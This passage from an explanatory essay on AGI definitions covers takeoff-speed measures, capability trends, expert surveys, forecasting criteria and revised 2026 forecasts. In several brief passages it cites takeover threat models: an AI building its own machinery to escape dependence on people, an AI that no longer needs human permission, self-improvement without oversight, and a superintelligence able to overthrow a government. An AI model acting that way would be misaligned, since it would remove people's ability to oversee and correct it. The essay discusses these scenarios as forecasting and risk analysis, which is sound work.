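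Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire skills in any domain, given enough time and information, and counts something as a requirement only if a system couldn't meet that definition without it. Institutional membership probably fails this test. A court won't let a machine sit as a judge, but that doesn't limit what the machine could learn to do. AI systems are also beginning to take part in the practices Bakshi has in mind. For example, an AI adds to the mathematical tradition it learned from when a mathematician uses its proof to prove something else.

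To make the theory testable, Bakshi predicts that scores for cultural transmission and institutional intelligence will rise and fall together across different kinds of AI, much more closely than either does with scores for causal reasoning. The prediction fails if causal reasoning tracks cultural transmission just as closely across at least ten comparisons of models. Bakshi would measure cultural transmission by how well a model learns from a few examples in different subjects, which is a problem because a person with a good memory might do this very well without any contact with other people.

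Bakshi also uses the ARC-AGI puzzles to argue that gains on one test don't carry over to the next. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, but similar models then scored from single digits to about 20% on the second. Less than two years after o3's result, Astra scored above 60% on the third version in ARC Prize's tests, even with the standard harness. Systems did poorly on each new version at first, but later systems soon did much better.

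Bakshi makes a modest claim about institutions. The evidence doesn't settle whether a single AGI would be insufficient, meaning that no individual system could be generally intelligent, or merely incomplete, meaning that it could not do everything a civilisation does. Insufficiency would be a startling result, whereas incompleteness is almost certain and applies equally to every human being.

### From a shared origin to a single bearer

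Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because many people can create something together that a single person or machine can later hold.

Shalizi tells a story that illustrates this, although he uses it for another purpose. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program that proved theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with one part of the program. Each person carried out the instructions on their card whenever another part called for them, and together they proved the theorems, although none of them was responsible for the whole. Shalizi enjoys how hard it becomes to tell the social organisation from the computer program. But a computer later ran the same program, so one machine could do what had taken a roomful of people.

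In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why someone had great influence, citing William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he disagreed that scientific progress was only linear, because scientists keep using new discoveries to make further ones. He also argued that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up discovery.

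Barak's simulated population would be a society, so it fits the premise that ability comes from organisation. But it could also run in one company's data centres, with a single owner and a definite start date. Something made of many minds can still be a single system in the sense that matters to a regulator or a rival. Yudkowsky similarly writes that it matters little whether one pictures a hundred agents or one, if from outside they pursue goals coherently.

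Simon's own theory of institutions weakens the inference further. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Shalizi explain that Simon traced institutions to the limits of individual minds. No official could keep track of every citizen, so states developed files, categories and statistics. If people distribute their thinking across institutions because each person can hold so little in mind, a mind with far greater capacity might need fewer institutions, or different ones.

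Farrell and Shalizi can reasonably reply that no organism or machine can take in its environment in full detail, so every mind has to rely on simplified summaries. Macaques avoid endless fights by exchanging signals that show which animal gives way to which, and human societies use prices and censuses. A more capable AI would escape some human limits, but its world would be full of other capable AIs and much harder to keep track of than ours, so it might need institutions as much as we do.

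This is probably the best reason to expect AI to remain social, but it doesn't follow that each participant will be less than general. People depend on institutions too, and a surgeon still has surgical skill even though operations also require nurses, anaesthetics and clean water.

### When did the process begin?

A civilisation's intelligence has no obvious starting point. Veitas and Weinbaum trace the process back to the first toolmakers, about 2.5 million years ago. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi joked that the Singularity was the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He was thinking of markets and modern bureaucracies, which he described as vast, inhuman systems that never stop calculating. In their 2026 essay, he and Farrell treat AI as the latest stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. Evans and colleagues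 write that the intelligence explosion is "already here", in reasoning models and in teams of people and machines.

Most of these dates are for the Singularity or an intelligence explosion, and none of these writers proposes that AGI arrived with the stone axe. But defining AGI as a civilisation's growing intelligence raises the same problem. The term would apply to the scribe's grain store and Victorian London as well as to a data centre, so it would no longer help describe what has changed since 2020.

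A similar problem arises with the popular comparison between capitalism and superintelligent AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) responds to an article by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang that made this comparison. The post agrees that both can pursue one goal relentlessly while ignoring everything else people value. But evolution does this too, and politics pursues electability in much the same way. The resemblance is real, but a description that fits all of these can't define any one of them.

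Yudkowsky thinks the wide definition can also make people complacent. He calls the mistake "precedented, therefore harmless", and compares it to not worrying about a supernova because we have coped with hydrogen bombs. Both release energy by fusing atomic nuclei, but our experience with hydrogen bombs wouldn't help us cope with a supernova. Likewise, civilisation has always improved its own tools, but we can't infer from this what will happen when the tools make those improvements themselves.

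The defenders' best answer is that the word "artificial" limits the definition. They can say that civilisation has always had general intelligence, and that AGI is the process of machines taking over a large share of its thinking. Literacy spread in a similar way. Few people in England could read in 1400 and nearly everyone could by 1900, so the country did change, even though nobody can name the day it became literate. On this version, the grain store doesn't count as AGI because people did all the thinking.

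This answer resolves the worst of the problem, but it means giving up the claim that no single thing has general intelligence. England became literate over centuries, but each person who learned to read could do so from a particular year of their life. AGI might similarly spread through a civilisation with no clear beginning while individual systems became generally intelligent one after another. If five companies each had such a system, each system would have the ability itself, just as each of five doctors in a town knows medicine even though the town could manage without one of them. The ability would seem to belong to the whole group because losing any one system would make little difference.

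Defenders of the stronger claim would have to show that no machine could keep its general ability without a society to support it. AI systems currently depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, and usually for a choice of problems. Yudkowsky imagines a system that could design proteins to order, use them to build its own machinery, and so do without most of the human economy. If such a system is possible, this dependence could end; otherwise, even a brilliant machine would need a working society for as long as it ran.

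## Does gradual mean slow?

People who think of AGI as a process usually expect it to be gradual, but that word can refer to three different predictions, none of which implies the others. Each system might be only a little better than the last. The change might take decades. Or there might be no point after which the outcome is settled, so that people can always correct their mistakes later.

Gradual change can be hard to reverse. A language can die over most of a century without any jump, but once parents stop speaking it to their children it is almost certain to die out, even though the last speaker may live for another seventy years. Other changes are sudden but easy to reverse. In March 2020 millions of office workers started working from home within a few weeks, and many of them later went back to the office. Change can also be smooth and very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff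 speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height.

### What counts as a slow takeoff

A takeoff is AI's advance from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page from the LessWrong forum, has only two categories, soft for takeoffs that last years or decades and hard for those that last minutes, days or months. A six-month takeoff would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and hard by LessWrong's.

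The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't depend on total duration. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, he expected output to double in eight years before it doubled in two. At its present growth of about 3% a year, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. The following path would count as a slow takeoff:

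| Time output takes to double | Growth per year | Years since the start | Output at the end (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 8 | 200 |
| 4 years | 19% | 12 | 400 |
| 2 years | 41% | 14 | 800 |
| 1 year | 100% | 15 | 1,600 |

Output grows sixteenfold in 15 years, and half of the final total appears in the last year. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, output would become infinite at the end of year 16, so something would have to interrupt the pattern.

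A takeoff can also pass the four-year test even if growth jumps. Growth could jump from 3% to 19%, stay there for four years, and then jump to 100%.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times in history when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that case are sparser. By the general form of Christiano's test, both were fast takeoffs, even though they happened too slowly for anyone alive at the time to have noticed.

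Christiano's choice of the word "slow" has therefore caused a lot of confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner than a sharp one, because developers would use each improvement in AI to make the next. In a sharp takeoff, they would make little serious use of AI in their research until near the end. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI is near than if it is far away.

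Other definitions refer to what AI can do instead of economic output. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He predicted about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, but gave about a 20% chance that going from 20% to 100% would take more than ten years.

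The wording "could readily automate" matters because people can keep doing a task for years after a machine could do it. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, therefore separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact.

### Smooth progress and sudden effects

Christiano expected economic changes to provide plenty of warning before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI. He argued that someone will first build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would already have had that effect. He said that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, but almost sustaining one is not much use.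 He also returned to his comparison with chimpanzees, which he said have at least 95% of our brain design but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while people who build AI will be trying to make it useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might be different but gives no reason to expect any particular curve. Since then developers have sold a long series of language models, each somewhat more useful than the last, which fits Christiano's expectation. His prediction about world output remains untested.

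Output can also change abruptly while the technology changes gradually. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%.

| Year | AI part | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | |
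| 1 | 0.4 | 102.9 | 103.3 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 106.0 | 107.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 109.2 | 115.6 | 7% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 112.4 | 138.0 | 19% |
| 5 | 102.4 | 115.8 | 218.2 | 58% |
| 6 | 409.6 | 119.3 | 528.9 | 142% |

The AI part quadruples every year, but an economist watching only the total would notice almost nothing for three years. This takeoff fails Christiano's test because output grows by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which starts midway through the fifth year. If the AI part tripled every year instead, the takeoff would pass.

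The example overstates AI's effect on total output, because whatever machines produce in abundance gets cheaper and so counts for less in the total. This would delay the acceleration and might prevent it.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. One of his reasons was that bureaucracy would limit the benefit of faster research. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he pointed out, so an AI that did it in an hour would save very little time. The best-known sceptics about a fast takeoff give much the same reason for expecting AI's economic effects to be slow, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could ever get round the obstacles.

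### The argument that effects take decades

The sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, also argue that AGI is not a milestone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call all three technologies "normal", but they don't mean that the technologies are unimportant.

They divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as the language model. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. People and firms then have to adopt the products. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, takes longer still. For example, a better language model might take months to train. A company could need another year to build a program around it that writes up patients' notes, and hospitals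 might spend many years deciding whether to trust the program and changing how doctors and nurses work.

Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Many factory owners later replaced their steam engines with large electric motors but kept the old layout, in which machines stood wherever belts and shafts could reach them. The big productivity gains came mostly in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work.

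The Industrial Revolution was slow too by this standard. Annual growth averaged less than 3%, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider remarkable only because it continued for decades. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so one of the largest changes in human history was far slower than a takeoff in Christiano's sense. They add that the internet barely affected growth.

These cases are good evidence that a very important technology can spread slowly, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Electricity needed new wires, motors and buildings, whereas offices already have the computers they need to use a language model. Factory owners also had to work out the new layout for themselves, while a capable AI could help firms adopt it. But giving every employee a chatbot is like replacing the steam engine and keeping the belts. Firms still have to reorganise, and nobody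 yet knows how much AI will shorten that process.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that he expected AGI to blend into existing economic growth. As Wu reports his view, the growth curve will have no sharp bend that people could later identify as the turning point. This is a prediction about output, so it is compatible with sudden improvements in what AI can do. AGI could still be important, because growth may have stayed roughly steady for so long only because each new technology took over as the gains from earlier ones ran out, and AI could be the next.

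Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, more clearly separate the speed of AI progress from the speed of its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think people and organisations will influence the pace of social change more than capabilities will. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to keep existing institutions exactly as they are.

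In medicine, one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but trials on patients take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could safely change how drugs are tested, and whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing. If so, the decades-long timeline in the 2025 essay depends partly on policy, and better institutions could shorten it.

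In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that people can and should stay in control of AI, which is close to the prediction that nothing will be irreversibly settled. Slow diffusion supports that prediction by giving people time to notice problems and respond, but it doesn't guarantee it, as the example of the dying language shows.

### How fast the models are improving

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, about two months after GPT-6 Astra set the previous record of 169. At the earlier rate, that five-point gain would have taken about four months, but one release is too little to establish a new trend.

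Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests whether progress has sped up by fitting several patterns to the same data, including a straight line, two lines that meet at a break, and curves that bend steadily upwards. Adding a break can always improve the fit a little, so the analysis includes one only if the improvement outweighs a statistical penalty for extra complexity.

The index mostly suggests fast, fairly steady progress rather than jumps. But a point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, just as each whole step in earthquake magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy as the one before. A steady 14 points a year could therefore have increasingly large or increasingly small effects. The index alone can't show whether those effects will take decades.

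Another measure of progress is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It is measured after pretraining but before developers train the model further to reason and follow instructions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the figures for OpenAI's models, which the company had measured on its own code. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 of those models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

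Even if the estimate is right, it describes a change in speed, not a jump in the loss itself. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for that change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up by using two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The comparison therefore starts from an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, but accepts that it could be, partly because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

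Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o and o3. They scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that if the loss of models that anyone can download stayed the same, their scores on the Epoch index would still rise about half as fast as the best scores among such models.

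So loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR researchers for why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the Epoch index did not. They suggest that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem.

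### From better models to finished work

Better benchmark scores don't translate directly into useful work. METR estimates the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time they would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of this kind with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

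That gap is large, but it needn't mean a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI doubled every six months, the gap would close in two and a half years. Naam argues, however, that the gap is widening.

Even an AI that works as well as the benchmarks suggest may not lead to finished results any sooner. In science, for example, if AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck may move to later ones, such as testing and checking.

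Suppose a laboratory can test four ideas a month, and AI helps its staff come up with six a month instead of four. After a year the laboratory has 24 untested ideas and has completed no more tests than it would have without AI. It may still benefit, because the staff can choose the best four of the six ideas each month and can use some of the time AI saves them to run tests.

A backlog of this kind would fit Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that invention alone is not enough. But the backlog wouldn't have to last decades, because laboratories would have a reason to buy robots or hire technicians to clear it.

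### AI that does AI research

The main uncertainty is whether AI that does AI research would remove these bottlenecks. In Davidson's framework, better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and speeds up work on hardware and algorithms, and all of this leads to better AI. If the loop is strong enough, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, and progress can be extremely fast without a jump at any point.

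Even then, the slowest part of the work limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work of developing a model 100 times as fast, while the remaining 10% is waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. The whole project then goes about nine times as fast. A hospital that used the model would see much less difference. If a diagnostic tool took one year to invent and another ten to test and introduce, inventing it nine times as fast would cut the total from eleven years to a little over ten.

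It is unclear whether this loop has already started to speed up progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

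Some people think AI coding agents explain why Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that improvement in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when agents weren't good enough to be the cause. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

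If AI comes to do most AI research, some obstacles to adoption will shrink. AI could write the software that connects a new system to a firm's old ones, plan a reorganisation and train the staff. A trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, although better simulations might reduce the need for such trials. Other delays exist because somebody has to give permission. These will last only if people keep requiring permission, and Yudkowsky fears an AI that no longer needs it.

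An AI company also doesn't have to wait for hospitals, courts or schools before it uses its models in its own research. Capabilities could therefore advance quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed little, and the outcome might be decided there before growth figures showed anything unusual. The companies' chief scientists are worried about something like this. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve and warning against AI that improves itself without human oversight. He also pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay below such a limit while its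 models became much more capable.

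## How does the definition change the forecast?

Two people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they are predicting different events. Even a small change in the description of the event can change the predicted date a lot.

### One survey, two dates

The clearest evidence comes from an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to ignore anything where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and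 to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

| What machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

The years 2047 and 2116 are where the averaged curves reach 50%, which is not quite the same as the median answer.

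An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The 2022 dates were also far apart, at 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found the same pattern among 352 researchers, who on average gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years.

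Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to go. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

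The assumption about science probably explains little, since respondents would have to think a long disruption very likely for it to explain more. The other explanations are more plausible. People can easily agree that a machine could do "every task" without picturing any of them, but find it harder to agree that it could replace a surgeon once they have spent a minute imagining the operation.

The format of the question also mattered. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do every task. The other half estimated the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group gave a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34, although both were forecasting the same event. So some of the variation in AGI forecasts comes from how the question is asked, and a carefully worded definition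 won't remove it.

These forecasts are now outdated. The same survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came after about three years.

Other surveys are hard to compare with this one because they used different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked about machines that could "collectively" do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That definition is easier to meet because a collection of specialised programs would qualify, the programs could fail at nearly a tenth of the tasks, and they would have to beat only a typical worker at the rest.

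More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying a panel of experts in repeated waves. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the ninth wave, in which the experts thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 0.3% chance of happening before the end of 2030 and a 2% chance before the end of 2050. Those figures can't be turned into a date for AGI, because someone might expect AGI soon and think it will be safe. The institute also reports that the best AI models are now nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters. That may improve forecasts of AGI, but even a perfect forecaster would give different dates if two definitions of AGI described events that happen at different times.

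### How an AGI question resolves

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms have to decide whether a forecast came true, so they need written conditions for deciding, called resolution criteria. Surveys don't need them, because nobody has to decide whether a respondent was right. Resolution criteria for AGI questions fall into roughly four kinds.

The simplest event to forecast is an announcement, which suits the product view. A prediction market might cover whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2029, and in principle anyone could settle it by reading the company's statements. But the result can depend heavily on the wording. When Greg Brockman personally claimed AGI in September 2026, a market on whether a senior executive would claim it should have resolved "yes" that day, while a market on a formal declaration should have stayed open.

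Names can also change when abilities have not. In September 2026, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that President Trump was trying to rebrand AI with a term that already had a technical meaning. By November, the federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), although some experts thought the new term more aspirational than accurate. A 2025 forecast that the government would say it was using superintelligence within two years would arguably have come true because of the name change.

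The second kind of criterion is a set of tests. The forecasting platform Metaculus has two well-known such questions, one for "weakly general" AI and a stronger one for general AI. Each requires a single, unified system to pass four tests.

| Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|
| Pass as human in a typed conversation, at the standard of a now-defunct contest called the Loebner Prize | Pass as human for two hours, with text, images and audio, against judges who try to catch it out |
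| Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns are ambiguous without common sense | Average 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT | Solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions |

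Both questions concern when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a secret or untested system doesn't count. In June 2026, the central forecast of about 1,700 people on Metaculus for the weak question was 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. Leading models could already do school mathematics easily, so much of the remaining uncertainty was presumably about the other tests and whether anyone would run all four on one system under the rules.

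The strong question may still be too easy. The person who created Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model might pass even if it could not develop new abilities for itself. Traders put the chance that the question was too weak at 76%, but the market is tiny and uses play money, so the figure shows little more than that the worry exists. The question is very demanding in another respect, because a system that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't handle the wheels of a model car.

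A third kind of criterion is a specific ability, which forecasters increasingly define by a choice a company would make. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses three milestones of this general kind. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The last milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

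A choice between a human team and an AI team combines quality, speed and cost, which OpenAI's word "outperform" leaves separate. A company might also choose the AI team while people are still useful. A farmer in 1940 might have given up all his horses rather than his tractor, even though he still used horses in the wet corner of a field. But companies hardly ever face this choice, since they can have both teams, so outsiders would have to guess what a company would do or take its word.

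Economic criteria, the fourth kind, suit the process view. Some use a rate of growth. Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, for example, is whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Others use the share of work that machines do. An economic criterion can be very precise but have little to do with intelligence, as with the profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on.

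Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI, which is easy to water down. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a more physical milestone, a self-sufficient population of AI systems. If every human suddenly died, these systems could keep the power stations running, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely. Early in 2026, Cotra thought AI might reach this milestone within five years and was more likely than not to reach it within ten.

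This milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do, because even a brilliant system would lose power when the first electrical transformer failed if it had no robots to repair it. Cotra counts that as an advantage. People who say AGI is already here may find the forecast absurd, which reveals a disagreement that is easy to miss when everyone uses the word "AGI". Nobody could safely run the test, though, and Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and no one is sure how easily they could be replaced.

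### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters revised their dates after METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of benchmarks, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the questions were. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

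Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. An increase from 1 to 1.9 adds 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, which gives roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. They call the METR report the biggest single influence on their new forecast. The report is weaker support than it may appear, because METR stressed that the 80% was uncertain and removed from the public version its evidence that computing power could not explain the acceleration.

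Other people changed their minds at about the same time. Patel had recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026). *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some people were going too far. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Christiano's new estimate. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

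| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
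| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Only a few of these forecasts can be compared directly. The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz disagree slightly about the same event in the same year. Patel's two dates are for different events, and the second depends on the first because Patel expects automated AI research to make a great deal of progress in one year. Sentinel's date can't be compared with the others without its definition of "superhuman".

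Some of the forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's estimate assumes no slowdown at all. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down. If companies did, and 2027 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been right.

Erdil's two figures are compatible because they forecast different events. In the conversation, he gave a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, AI will start improving AI research so quickly that it might achieve ten years of progress in six months with a roughly fixed supply of chips. His 14-year figure is for the automation of all work, and this research loop is one possible route to it. A headline writer could cite the first figure to report that he sees a serious chance of superintelligence by 2029, or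 the second to report that he thinks AGI is 14 years off.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose the explosion has a 20% chance and always leads to full automation by 2040. The median of 2040 means the total chance by then is 50%, so the other 80% of cases must contribute 30 percentage points, which means full automation happens by 2040 in 37.5% of them. Now suppose robots and factories take so long to build that an explosion leads to full automation by 2040 only half the time. It then contributes 10 points, and the other cases must contribute 40, so full automation happens by 2040 in half of them. Both versions fit the headline figures, so you can't tell from those figures how quickly robots and factories are expected to be built. The figures could be consistent even if they were about the same event, since a median of 2040 allows a 20% chance that it happens much earlier.

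Comparing forecasts is much more informative when they are for the same event. Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. The recent trend in research ability gave July or September 2027, the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These dates span less than a year and a half, and the spread reflects uncertainty about the evidence because all the forecasts are for the same event.

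A fixed definition also lets readers see when forecasters change their minds. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers can tell that the forecast changed and the milestone did not, which they can't tell from Jensen Huang's announcements that AGI had arrived.

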